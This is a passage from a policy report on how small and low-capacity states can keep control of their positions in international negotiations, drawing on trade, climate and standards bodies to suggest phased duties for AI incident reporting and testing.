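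National patent offices handled the subject almost alone, and Mauritania's had three employees. Their officials earned at most $3,000 a year. WIPO paid for them to attend its annual assembly, where two weeks of daily allowances came to roughly a year's salary. Some also hoped for a job or consultancy at WIPO. Such an official would need unusual independence to oppose a text that WIPO favoured, even if nobody asked for anything in return.

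Objections came too late. A Canadian campaign group, RAFI, learned of the text a week before the signing. The Organisation of African Unity warned that the rules on plants contradicted a position African heads of state had taken in 1998. The OAU had its own model law on plants, but supporters lost time finding money to translate it into French.

#### The governments' own reasons

The member governments had reasons to agree beyond the bad advice they received. OAPI argued that stronger protection would attract investment and technology, and a senior patent official in Benin said that foreign inventors would not share technology without it. A common system also spared poor countries the cost of running their own. OAPI's director general defended the single timetable as a matter of solidarity. American trade preferences later depended partly on protecting intellectual property, which may explain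 some ratifications, but the law creating them dates from 2000 and can't explain the 1999 text. Some observers thought that governments signed because they never expected to enforce the rules, and several governments did continue to import generics.

Outside the oil industry, foreign investment in the region hardly changed between 2002 and 2007, which weakens the investment argument. Deere attributes the result mainly to weak national offices, a strong regional office and donors who worked through both, and concludes that neither national interest nor foreign pressure explains it alone.

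Copyright is a useful check on that conclusion because the agreement left copyright administration to national governments. WIPO supplied draft copyright laws to Congo, Guinea and Mali, and advised several other members. By the end of 2007, only Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Chad had brought their laws into line. WIPO helped in both fields, but stricter rules spread quickly only where a regional office could act for all members. About 95% of that office's income came from fees, mostly on applications by foreign companies, so members could not restrain it through its budget.

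The effects lasted. In 2006 the heads of three national offices did not know that the WTO had extended their countries' deadline in 2005. Members revised the agreement again in 2015, partly to address their economic and social concerns, according to OAPI's *Bangui Agreement*. Yet *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation* (2024) still finds that the legal framework is problematic and that the poorest members make too little use of their extra time. Small island states that take their AI rules from a regional template could easily end up in the same position.

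### The Advisory Centre on WTO Law

The best example of independent help also comes from trade. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), an intergovernmental body in Geneva, has acted as a law office for developing countries since 2001. Its free legal advice covers draft proposals and committee work as well as disputes, according to ACWL's *Legal Advice*, so a delegate can ask what a clause would mean before agreeing to it.

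ACWL's *Organisational Structure* describes how the centre limits its donors' influence. Eleven rich countries have each paid at least $1 million into its endowment or annual budgets, but ACWL rules bar them from using the service. Developing-country members also contribute, while least developed countries can use the centre without joining or contributing. The board has six members besides the executive director: developing countries nominate three, rich countries two and least developed countries one. These six serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

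The centre charges for representing a country in a dispute. Its categories depend on a country's share of world trade, adjusted upwards for income per person, so they are not strictly income groups. ACWL's *Fees* gives these rates in Swiss francs:

| Client | Fee per hour | Most it can pay for a full dispute, including appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 40 | 34,160 |
| Category C | 162 | 138,348 |
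| Category B | 243 | 207,522 |
| Category A | 324 | 276,696 |

In 2024 the members moved nine small, vulnerable economies into category C, which cut their dispute fees by almost 40%, ACWL announced.

When two clients are on opposite sides of a case, the centre's staff normally act for whichever asked first, and an outside lawyer or law firm acts for the other on agreed terms, according to ACWL's *External Counsel*. The rule is sensible, though it favours the government that notices a problem sooner.

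By the end of 2025, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law had given more than 4,140 legal opinions and helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all WTO disputes since it opened (ACWL, 2026). Thirty-six countries asked for its advice in 2025. Only eight of them were least developed countries, although more than 30 such countries are entitled to it, and free legal advice is of little use to a ministry that doesn't recognise when it has a legal question.

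The volume of legal help does not prove influence, but there is some evidence on its results. Bown and McCulloch found in *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* that the centre had brought few new countries into the dispute system. Countries that already used the system seemed to get more from it, as they more often sued alone, took cases further and fought over smaller amounts of trade.

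An AI version would be harder to build because WTO lawyers interpret binding rules with decades of rulings behind them, whereas most AI safety texts are voluntary and much of the difficulty is technical. Many of the people who can judge a model evaluation work for frontier developers or the governments that host them. The funding model should carry over more easily. Norway and Finland, the apparent sponsors of the Call for Control, already help pay for the trade centre, so they could hardly object in principle to funding advice that might be used against their own drafts.

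### Paying for delegates in the climate talks

The UN climate convention has a trust fund that pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country, and three from least developed countries and small island states, as Klöck and colleagues explain. Many countries could not attend the technical sessions without it. Since the money doesn't depend on what a delegate says, it probably distorts positions very little. But three delegates cannot cover a climate conference, where even a team of 15 may be too small to take part fully.

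The fund also depends on voluntary contributions. For 2024 and 2025 it had a budget of €13.5 million and spent €8.8 million, or 65%, according to UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026). Some of the money may have gone unspent because delegates did not travel. But the secretariat can spend only cash it has already received, and it says the timing and level of contributions are hard to predict.

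The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, showed what this means for a delegation. Hotel prices soared, and the UN raised the daily allowance from $144 to $197. Newswav's *COP30*, which carries a Reuters report, put the number of funded delegates at 374, from 144 countries. Climate Home News (2025) understood that the fund did not have enough to guarantee the higher rate to the usual number. As an illustration, if the money for allowances had stayed the same, it would have covered

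374 × 144 ÷ 197 = 273 delegates,

or about 100 fewer.

Funding shortages also affected forms of help that cost less than flights. The 2024 session in Bonn had shorter meeting hours and no virtual participation, and the secretariat could not afford planned online courses for negotiators. The shorter hours may have suited tired two-person teams, but the loss of remote access did not.

### Offers of help on AI in 2026

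A small ministry can't yet count on a travel allowance for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance like the one for the climate talks. The allowance matters less for the Dialogue, because a country's New York mission can cover the 2027 session. A government offered one ticket should ask whether it can use the money for the consultations before the Geneva summit instead.

The AI Capacity Development Network started in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with UN support. It links AI centres on four continents, according to JKUAT, a Kenyan university and founding member. Universities, governments, companies and development agencies make in-kind contributions, such as courses, computing time or datasets. The network also plans "policy blueprints" for national AI centres. These need more care than the courses because a blueprint is a ready-made draft, and a company that provides one may also hope to sell computers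 to the centre. JKUAT's announcement includes no budget or measure of success. JKUAT says the network will let African priorities shape AI, and it is reasonable to hold the network to that aim.

The proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would be much larger if voluntary donors met its $3 billion target. Until governments create it, nobody can say who would choose its projects. Before planning around the fund, a ministry should ask how much donors have pledged and how much they have paid, because the fund can spend only the money it has received.

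China and Western governments already train officials and fund AI work. In 2024 China promised ten AI workshops and training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Britain, Canada and others announced an £80 million programme at the time of the Bletchley summit, mostly for Africa. Its aims included AI regulatory frameworks in at least ten countries and more global influence for at least five African ones. The goal of more influence is unusual and welcome, but the target for frameworks could reward a country for adopting one quickly, whether or not it fits.

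Companies also pay for some of this work. In 2024 the US State Department and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a partnership worth more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. In 2025 Microsoft said it would train a million South Africans in AI skills by 2026. Skills courses pose little risk to a state's negotiating position, but a course that teaches regulators how to regulate AI is riskier if a company they will regulate designed it.

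| Offer | Who pays | Who sets the content | What the organisers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the UN Dialogue | The delegate's government, or a donor if one offers | The delegate's government | Attendance |
| AI Capacity Development Network | Members and partners, in kind | The member centres and contributors | No published measure in the launch announcement |
| Global Fund (proposed) | Voluntary donors | Not settled | Not settled |
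| Chinese workshops | The Chinese government | Chinese ministries and hosts | Workshops and countries attending |
| British-Canadian programme | Governments and a foundation | Funders with African partners | Laboratories, frameworks, countries with influence |
| Company training | The company, sometimes with a government | Mostly the company | People trained |

Counting trainees is easy, and older organisations do it too. The WTO trained more than 13,000 officials in 2025 and fully or partly met 80% of its performance targets, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025*. The number trained doesn't measure whether any of those officials ever changed a clause. A donor could instead check, a year after the training, whether each official still works on the subject and has submitted any written proposals.

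### Shared expertise from the UN panel and the safety report

A government can avoid depending on one donor's experts by using evidence produced for all governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the obvious source. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from all five UN regions, normally with no more than two of the same nationality. Even so, at least 153 of the 193 UN member states have no national on the panel.

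The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The margin gives the panel a strong claim to speak to most governments, but the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has not accepted it.

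The panel's preliminary report came out less than five months later, in time for the first Global Dialogue. According to Chatham House, the report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and run by companies. A delegate can quote both findings to argue for independent testing, much as the islands quoted the climate convention's own review on 1.5°C.

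The report has weaknesses as a negotiating aid. It ranges from sexual deepfakes to the environmental impact of data centres, and five months was a short time to cover so many subjects. A ministry with three staff already knows that the field is fragmented, and would gain more from a list of the few instruments likely to bind it. The panel's mandate bars it from telling governments what to do. This protects the panel's neutrality, but it means that the officials with the least time must take the hardest step, deciding what to do, themselves.

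The International AI Safety Report is narrower and more detailed. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a secretariat in the British government. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, and had the final say on its content. Of the 30 countries that nominated advisers, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were African, and only Rwanda was a least developed country.

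The Safety Report is probably the better source on technical questions, such as how far a safety test can be trusted. In a UN negotiation, other delegations will find the panel's report harder to dismiss, because most of their governments voted for the panel. A small delegation can take its argument from the Safety Report and cite the panel's report wherever the two agree.

### Whether AI tools narrow the gap

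AI tools can now translate a draft, compare it with an existing treaty and propose wording, all jobs that small delegations struggle to staff. Some of the failures around the Bangui Agreement look easy to prevent today. An AI tool could translate the African model law into French in minutes and list the clauses in the agreement that went beyond TRIPS.

The tested evidence comes from related legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, gave American law students six legal tasks to do with one of two AI tools or without AI. The tools raised productivity significantly on five of the six tasks, by between 34% and 140%, and improved the quality of the work. One of the tools also made up some material. Current models are much stronger, so the gains could well be larger. But the trial tested students on set tasks, not delegates in a negotiation.

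The UNFCCC reports that its secretariat has successfully piloted an AI tool for finding official documents. Another of its tools handled more than 2,000 questions about visas. Both should save a small team time. Nobody seems to have tested whether a delegation with such tools gets more of its wording into a text than one without them. Large delegations have the same tools and more people to act on the answers, so the tools could help small delegations keep up with the reading without narrowing the gap in bargaining.

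A ministry that uses a frontier model to analyse rules on frontier models is also relying on an outside supplier, one of the companies the rules affect. It can run the same question through models from two countries and have an official check every clause cited in the answers. It should keep its fallback position out of any service whose operator can read what users type.

### Deciding on an offer

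A three-person desk can go through the following steps in a few days for most offers, but should take longer over a draft law or treaty.

1. **Write down what the country wants before replying.** A paragraph is enough. Without one, the adviser's position tends to become the country's by default.
2. **Ask who pays, who chose the experts and what each wants from the text.** An interest is no reason to refuse help, but it is a reason to find a second reader.
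3. **Choose the traveller.** The ministry should pick its own delegate, accept no more than the standard UN allowance and tell the delegate in writing that the trip carries no obligation.
4. **Compare any draft with the country's existing duties.** Mark each clause that goes further or applies sooner, and ask the donor to justify it. If the donor can't, cut the clause.
5. **Show the draft to another ministry and to someone the donor doesn't pay.** For an AI rule, that could be the health ministry and a university lecturer.
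6. **Refuse help that depends on a vote or a signature, or that leaves no time for a second opinion.** It is often possible to accept the training and decline the draft that comes with it.
7. **Keep a record of the wording.** After each meeting, note which sentences the delegation proposed and who first wrote them. If the donor wrote all of them three meetings in a row, the country should change its adviser or send its own two sentences next time.

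## Negotiating the terms of the text

A delegation that keeps control of its position still has to settle which duties its government will accept, by what date and with whose money. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO, most poor countries signed before anyone had worked out the cost. The round ended in 1994 with a single package of agreements, so a government could not join the WTO and opt out of an agreement it had no means to apply.

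### The $150 million estimate

Five years later, Finger and Schuler estimated the cost of some of these duties in a World Bank paper, *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* (1999). They looked at the three agreements on customs valuation, on food safety and animal and plant health, and on intellectual property (TRIPS). Their figures came from the kind of projects poor countries would now need. Argentina had spent more than $80 million on plant and animal health, Hungary more than $40 million on its slaughterhouses alone, and Mexico more than $30 million on intellectual property laws and enforcement. Together these come to $150 million. Finger and Schuler found development budgets for 12 least developed countries, and in eight of them the yearly budget was smaller than that.

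The number gives a rough sense of the problem's scale, but a finance ministry couldn't budget from it. None of the three countries was among the poorest, and Argentina spent largely to get its food into foreign markets, which the agreement doesn't require. The calculation compares several years of spending with one year's budget. It also leaves out the benefits, as well as the cost of customs reform, which can easily exceed what Mexico spent.

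Their other argument, that much of the money would have been badly spent even if a donor had supplied it, has held up better. The valuation rules require customs officers to accept the price on the importer's invoice in most cases, which works where the office can audit the importer afterwards. In a port where containers wait for weeks and false invoices are common, the rule does not address the main problems and may reduce revenue.

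The round gave poorer members extra time, but the deadlines were fixed dates that did not depend on whether a country had built the capacity to comply. Developing countries generally had until 2000 to apply the valuation and TRIPS rules, and the least developed had until 2006 for most of TRIPS. Rich members' promises of help were too vague for anyone to enforce.

### Categories A, B and C

WTO members reversed the order in their next big agreement, the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which they concluded in 2013. It covers customs procedures, such as publishing fees and clearing perishable goods quickly. Dozens of governments assessed during the talks what the draft measures would require of them. A 2013 OECD study put the cost of introducing such measures at roughly €3.5 million to €19 million in the countries it examined, far below Finger and Schuler's figure.

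Each developing country sorts the measures into three categories for itself:

- **A:** it applies the measure when the agreement enters into force, or within a year after that if it is a least developed country.
- **B:** it applies the measure later, on a date it chooses and notifies.
- **C:** it applies the measure later and only after receiving help to build the capacity.

Under the agreement, if a country still lacks capacity, implementation "will not be required until implementation capacity has been acquired". No particular donor has to pay for any particular measure. But if nobody pays, the duty doesn't start, so exporters who want their goods to clear foreign borders faster have a reason to press their own governments to provide the money.

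Several rules stop category C from becoming a permanent exemption. Countries have to notify final dates, though the least developed had until August 2022, five and a half years after the agreement entered into force. A government that is going to miss a date has to warn the others beforehand, and it automatically gets up to 18 more months, or three years if it is a least developed country. If it still can't comply, a group of experts examines why. Other members can't bring a dispute against a least developed country over a B or C measure until eight years after it applies the measure.

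The WTO groups its members by development status instead of income. According to its figures for around 2025, developed members had implemented all of their commitments, developing countries about four-fifths and the least developed countries about half. These percentages are based on the dates that governments notify, so they rise as those dates pass and are weak evidence of what happens at border posts. Even so, the least developed countries' share has grown steadily under a timetable that they wrote themselves.

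### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's reporting rules, adopted in 2018, let a developing country that needs flexibility claim it clause by clause. Parties normally report seven greenhouse gases, for example, but a country using the flexibility can start with three. It can count in detail the sources that make up 85% of its total emissions, instead of 95%, and its latest figures can be three years old instead of two. The least developed countries and small island states may submit the two-yearly reports at their discretion.

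The country decides for itself whether it needs the flexibility. It has to name the clause, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve, but the experts who review the report are not allowed to question its decision. This is quicker than the trade system and spares a small ministry an argument about how poor it is. But the estimated date is not binding and no duty depends on donor support, so the government has less to bargain with than under the trade system. Explaining ten gaps may also take a three-person team about as long as filling two of them.

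### An incident-reporting duty written twice

The trade model could fit a duty that many governments want in AI, reporting serious incidents. The following text and figures are an illustration. Suppose that a serious incident is one in which an AI system contributes to a death, a long failure of an essential service or a break-in to someone else's computers. A uniform duty might read:

*Within twelve months of entry into force, each Party shall (a) inform the other Parties of any serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it; (b) require companies and public bodies on its territory to report such incidents to it; and (c) investigate each incident and publish its findings.*

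The same duty in A/B/C form might read:

*Paragraph (a) applies to every Party from entry into force. A Party with limited capacity may delay paragraph (b) to a date that it notifies, no more than three years later. It may delay paragraph (c) until 24 months after the help it has requested is in place. No Party may delay a duty that concerns a frontier model trained or first released on its territory.*

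The costs below assume that an official costs $30,000 a year including overheads, that five incidents a year need investigation, and that each investigation requires $20,000 of outside testing.

| Duty | Officials | Cost per year | Uniform text | A/B/C text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Inform others | 0.25 | $7,500 | Year 1 | A: at once |
| (b) Reporting law and register | 1.25 | $52,500, including $15,000 for the register | Year 1 | B: by year 3 |
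| (c) Investigate and publish | 2.5 | $175,000, including $100,000 for testing | Year 1 | C: 24 months after help arrives |
| Total | 4 | $235,000 | | |

A three-person AI desk costs $90,000 a year on the same assumptions, so the uniform duty would cost about 2.6 times as much. Under the second version, the country's cost starts at $7,500 and reaches $60,000 by the third year. The remaining $175,000 depends on outside help, and the negotiators should specify whether that help continues once the duty has begun.

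Small changes to the text matter more than they appear to. A delegate who gets the time limit for sending a notice changed from 24 hours to 72 saves more than a year's payroll for a duty desk. The 24-hour limit would need someone on duty around the clock all week, which takes about five people and $150,000 a year. The 72-hour limit needs no weekend shifts, because an office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday is shut for 63 hours and still has nine hours to send the notice.

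Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, proposed something similar at the UN Global Dialogue's safety session in July 2026. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine transcript of the session, records her proposing common minimum rules on terminology, testing and incident reporting that countries could phase in according to their institutional capacity. She did not propose making any duty conditional on a country receiving help, which is the part of the trade model that gives poor countries leverage.

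### Which safety duties can wait

A country's delay on AI safety can hurt other countries more than a delayed customs reform, which mostly hurts the country's own traders, or late emissions data from a small island, which barely affects the global total. At the July session, an adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that no shared system exists for reporting incidents, so regulators elsewhere may not hear about a failure before it happens again.

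A government can therefore ask who would be harmed if it delayed a requirement. In a country that only uses AI, annual reports, a national register, accredited auditors and a public testing laboratory can all come later, though its own citizens bear some risk in the meantime. Passing on warnings shouldn't wait, and it costs little. Testing before release, protection against model theft, and the ability to stop a model that is causing harm shouldn't wait either, but these fall mainly on developers and their home governments, which have the money. Developers and their home governments would also usually know of a fast-moving incident first, and could warn others within hours.

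The hardest case is a poor country with a large data centre. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned the session that developers may move their activities to places with weaker oversight. If a low-capacity state could delay every duty, a company might train a model there to avoid those duties, much as shipowners register ships in countries with looser rules. The last sentence of the A/B/C text is meant to prevent this. It would place no burden on most low-capacity states, and it answers the most serious objection to giving them more time.

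Delays also have different consequences in AI because the technology changes quickly. At the UN panel's estimated pace, the capacity of AI agents for software tasks would double five to nine times during a three-year delay. A category B date should therefore come with a review of whether the duty still makes sense. If help for category C hasn't arrived after, say, four years, the developer's home government could take over the investigation and share its findings.

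### How to trace influence

Better terms in a text do not show that a low-capacity state obtained them. To find out, a researcher needs the state's proposals, with their dates and exact words, and every available draft. Comparing the drafts in order shows when the words were added, weakened or removed. The researcher also needs to check whether anyone else wanted the same words, a step people tend to skip. If a large power asked for them first, the low-capacity state's proposal may have made no difference.

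A final text can make a country's influence look smaller or larger than it was. It won't show that a country kept a harmful clause out, so passages deleted from early drafts are worth examining closely. An official's notes on who spoke against those passages are even better evidence.

Costa Rica's proposal is a useful test case, although Costa Rica belongs to the OECD and isn't a typical low-capacity state. Bogantes asked for compatible incident reporting and for methods of testing AI in many languages. Both requests appeared in the key points that closed the session. But she co-chaired the session and read out those points herself, so their inclusion is weak evidence that she persuaded anyone.

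The next document was the main co-chairs' summary of the whole Dialogue. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and wide-ranging effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Incident reporting is not among them, and languages come up only in a list of AI's implications.

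Incident reporting then returned in September, in the Call for Control. It would be tempting to credit Costa Rica, but too many others had asked for the same thing:

- The head of the OECD had stressed incident reporting at the New Delhi summit in February, as Digital Watch recorded.
- France's summit of the G7 in June had discussed incident sharing with Kenya, India and other partner countries present, according to Tanner and colleagues.
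- Latvia asked for compatible incident reporting in the same session as Costa Rica, and its president later signed the Call for Control.
- Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both wanted a reporting system when they briefed the Security Council two days after the Call appeared, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

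The EU's AI Act also requires serious incidents to be reported. Costa Rica may have helped get the wording on incident reporting into the text, but it would very probably have appeared anyway. Common testing, one of the six parts of the framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown, has a similar history. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a common evaluation framework ten months earlier.

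Some countries have no proposals to trace. The chairs of the July session called on Botswana and Togo, but neither delegate came forward. A speaker from a responsible-AI centre at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology read out a proposal on incident reporting on behalf of a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa in time.

### Four requests in four AI texts

Low-capacity states and their allies have made four fairly specific requests: tests in local languages, incident sharing, liability for damage, and access to computing power. In the table, an "aim" is something the signatories or organisers want to happen, and a "mention" refers to the subject without requesting anything. None of the four texts is binding. The entries for Bridgetown come from published accounts of the summit.

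| Request | New Delhi declaration, February | UN co-chairs' areas of agreement, July | Call for Control, September | Bridgetown Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages | No commitment; local relevance is a theme | Mention of linguistic effects | Absent, but access to "trusted evaluation" is an aim | Guterres supported local testing; not in accounts of the Call |
| Incident sharing | No commitment | Absent | Aim | Guterres supported it; not in accounts of the Call |
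| Liability | No commitment | Absent | Absent | Mottley supported it; not in accounts of the Call |
| Computing access | Aim | Mention of the divide, with a general appeal for investment | Absent | Participants proposed regional pools; the Call urges spending on capacity |

None of the requests is written as a duty. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the New Delhi text, with 86 signatories at the time, made no concrete commitments to regulate AI and pointed to voluntary initiatives. The Call for Control has the strongest wording of the four. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, but this is still a request and has no effect until a government puts it into law.

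Computing access fares best in negotiations, probably because a government can endorse it without saying who will pay. Liability fares worst because it would settle that question, and it also has declared opponents. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly in September that his country would offer limited liability to companies operating with AI agents, as Jahangir and Hendrix noted. In a forum that works by consensus, Argentina could object on its own to the clause that Mottley wants, and the governments of the main developers might be glad to let it.

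Tests in local languages have better prospects than the table suggests, because some rich countries need them too. Latvia, whose language has about two million speakers, told the July session that the performance gap between large and small languages was widening. It also said that small languages need several times as many tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for use. Some of the work may happen without governments. A joint pledge in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* aims to collect language data with consent, set benchmarks and get model developers to use them. That could help speakers sooner than a treaty would, though a pledge gives regulators no right to see the results.

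The same comparison can test bargaining over a longer list of requests. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank set up by developing countries, made seven in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Two of them, capacity-building partnerships and compatible national rules, are in the co-chairs' four areas of agreement. The South Centre also wanted technology transfer to be mandatory, but the co-chairs called access to technology "essential", which creates no obligation. The four areas omit the request that would have affected AI companies most, which was to treat training data as a sovereign resource.

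According to Telecompaper, Finland's minister said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Call for Control. If so, a text that no low-income country signed helped shape the outcome of a summit in the Caribbean.

### Whether wider participation turns safety texts into development texts

Some people who worry about frontier risk fear that each new country that joins the talks will ask for computers and training, until safety is left off the agenda. There is some evidence for this. The South Centre's statement opens by calling AI "first and foremost a development issue", and the summits shifted their focus from safety to impact as they grew. The July Dialogue, the best example of wide participation so far, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of those countries (about 68%)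 had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. The co-chairs' areas of agreement mention neither testing nor human control of AI.

But development language appeared before participation widened. The Bletchley Declaration included approaches to help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building", a line quoted in Resilience Intel's *Bletchley Park the quest for AI safety* (2023). The Call for Control, which has mostly rich signatories, warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

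Developing countries also raised safety in July. Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations. Brazil supported independent audits and final human control over decisions. Pakistan argued that countries cannot trust what they cannot assess, and asked for help evaluating AI systems, which it treated as part of safety. In September, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, while India stressed each country's right to develop its own models.

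Delegates raised firm safety demands in the session, but these were missing from the areas of agreement afterwards. The most likely reason is that the wording had to be acceptable to all 163 delegations. Aims such as capacity-building stay in under that constraint because they require no money until someone asks for a budget, while duties on developers are dropped. Which countries are involved may matter more here than how many. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration but stayed out of the much firmer Call for Control.

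The claim is therefore about half right. Wider participation seems to add development aims, and texts that everyone must accept tend to be vague on safety, but there is little evidence that poor countries asked for the vagueness. Sorting sentences into "safety" and "development" also misleads, because some work is both. Most tallies would count a public laboratory that tests chatbots in Haitian Creole as capacity-building, though its tests also serve safety. 谭 reported that Mottley rejected the division at Bridgetown, saying that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and regulate AI systems. Asking who has to do what, and by when, is more informative. The New Delhi text doesn't commit any government to supplying a computer, so by that measure it is weak on development too.

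### The Manchester Compact

The next chance to test all this is the proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI, whose text has not yet been published. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

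Britain wants a single set of global principles and standards, which may cause trouble because Brazil and Ethiopia both said in the July session that they wanted national rules that work together without being identical. The G20 also has to satisfy Argentina, which opposes regulating in advance, and Türkiye, which wants a convention. Five of the G20's 19 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the Call for Control, as did the president of the European Commission. The compact's incident clause therefore starts with some support, and low-capacity states should get little credit if it survives.

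Most low-capacity states have no seat in the G20, but they may still have to meet the compact's terms if it becomes a model for laws and contracts elsewhere. Before the first British draft circulates, a government could send the African Union or another ally two sentences for the text. The first would let countries phase in duties in A/B/C form, with the exception for frontier developers. The second would ask developers to publish safety results in the languages of the countries where they sell.

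Those two sentences would also make influence fairly easy to trace. If they are missing from the first draft but appear in a later one, and no large member had proposed anything similar, low-capacity states will have good grounds to claim they changed the text. If "beneficial use" grows into three paragraphs on training while the disclosure clause loses its deadline, the drafts should show which governments asked for each change.

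## Taking part in technical standards and model testing

A duty to publish safety results leaves open which tests count, who runs them and what score is good enough. Engineers settle most of these questions in standards committees and testing institutes, often before diplomats are aware of them. Their standards and test methods are voluntary at first, but many later become part of laws and contracts.

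### How a voluntary standard gains force

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rule on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. Other members will find it hard to challenge a rule that follows the standard. The WTO's agreement on food safety names the bodies whose standards count, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run. A government may set stricter food limits than Codex does, but must justify them scientifically.

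Small exporters can use these rules too. An EU regulation allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which cans a different species, relied on a Codex standard that permitted names such as "Pacific sardines". It won at the WTO in 2002, with help from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. The judges held that a standard counts under WTO rules even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus, so a state's regulations can be judged against a standard it voted against.

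The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it clearly applies to AI inside a medical scanner or a car, but much less clearly to a chatbot sold as an online service. For chatbots, contracts will probably matter more. A bank can refuse to buy from any supplier without a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing an organisation's AI systems. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), a companion standard for the auditors who issue these certificates came out in July 2025. A software firm in a country with no qualified auditor would have to pay for one from abroad.

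Some governments adopt a standard because it saves them from writing a rule. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI standards have spread this way. The ITU's own governance report describes participation in AI standard-setting as skewed against civil society, small firms and much of the Global South.

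### The stages of an ISO/IEC standard

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, and each decides how to vote and which experts to send. A standard often takes around three years to develop.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | What a small national body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
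| Proposal | A member or partner proposes a project and its scope | Participating members vote, and at least five must offer experts | Ask for a missing subject |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | The group, by consensus, under its convenor | Supply one expert or a finished paragraph |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment on the text | Participating members, by consensus | Send comments with replacement wording |
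| Draft standard | National bodies outside the committee can vote too | Members that vote | Comment, or join others in voting no |
| Final draft | A yes-or-no vote | Members that vote | Very little |

A draft standard needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote, and the final draft must meet the same criteria (ISO, 2026). If 60 national bodies voted, 16 of them could block a draft. But voting comes only after experts have spent two years on the text and some companies have designed products around it.

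The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that the winners in these committees tend to be those who hear of a project early and arrive with an agreed national position. Technical skill and a large market are not enough, they argue, and latecomers pay to adapt. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies and found that European firms often did better than American ones. They attribute this to Europe's national bodies, which gather views through a single hierarchy, whereas many American standards organisations compete with each other.

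This evidence comes from rich countries and from product standards, so it doesn't show how a standards bureau with four engineers would fare. But learning of a draft two years late would probably put such a bureau at an even greater disadvantage than it puts an American company.

### Votes and attendance in food standards

Codex has a longer record of poor countries taking part, and one small state could have changed the result of one of its votes. In July 2012 its members voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and Brazil wanted the limits, which would make it harder for other countries to refuse their meat, and the EU and China opposed them. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied at 68 and the limits would have failed.

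About 40 Codex member countries cast no vote, and two more no votes from them would have tied the result. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say which states decided it. The EU and China kept their bans anyway. Codex rarely votes, so a government can't plan its standards work around another result this close.

The ractopamine vote helps the case for paying delegates to attend. The first Codex Trust Fund, which ran until 2015, paid for more than 2,000 people from developing and transition countries to go to Codex meetings. Evaluators found that it widened attendance, but had much weaker evidence that the delegates changed any standards. A delegate who arrives with no national position, and no data on what people at home eat, has little to submit. The fund that replaced it in 2016 moved most of the support from air tickets to multi-year grants for national Codex committees. Büthe and Mattli's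 argument would support this change. The funded attendance may well have produced some influence, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### The $670 million aflatoxin estimate

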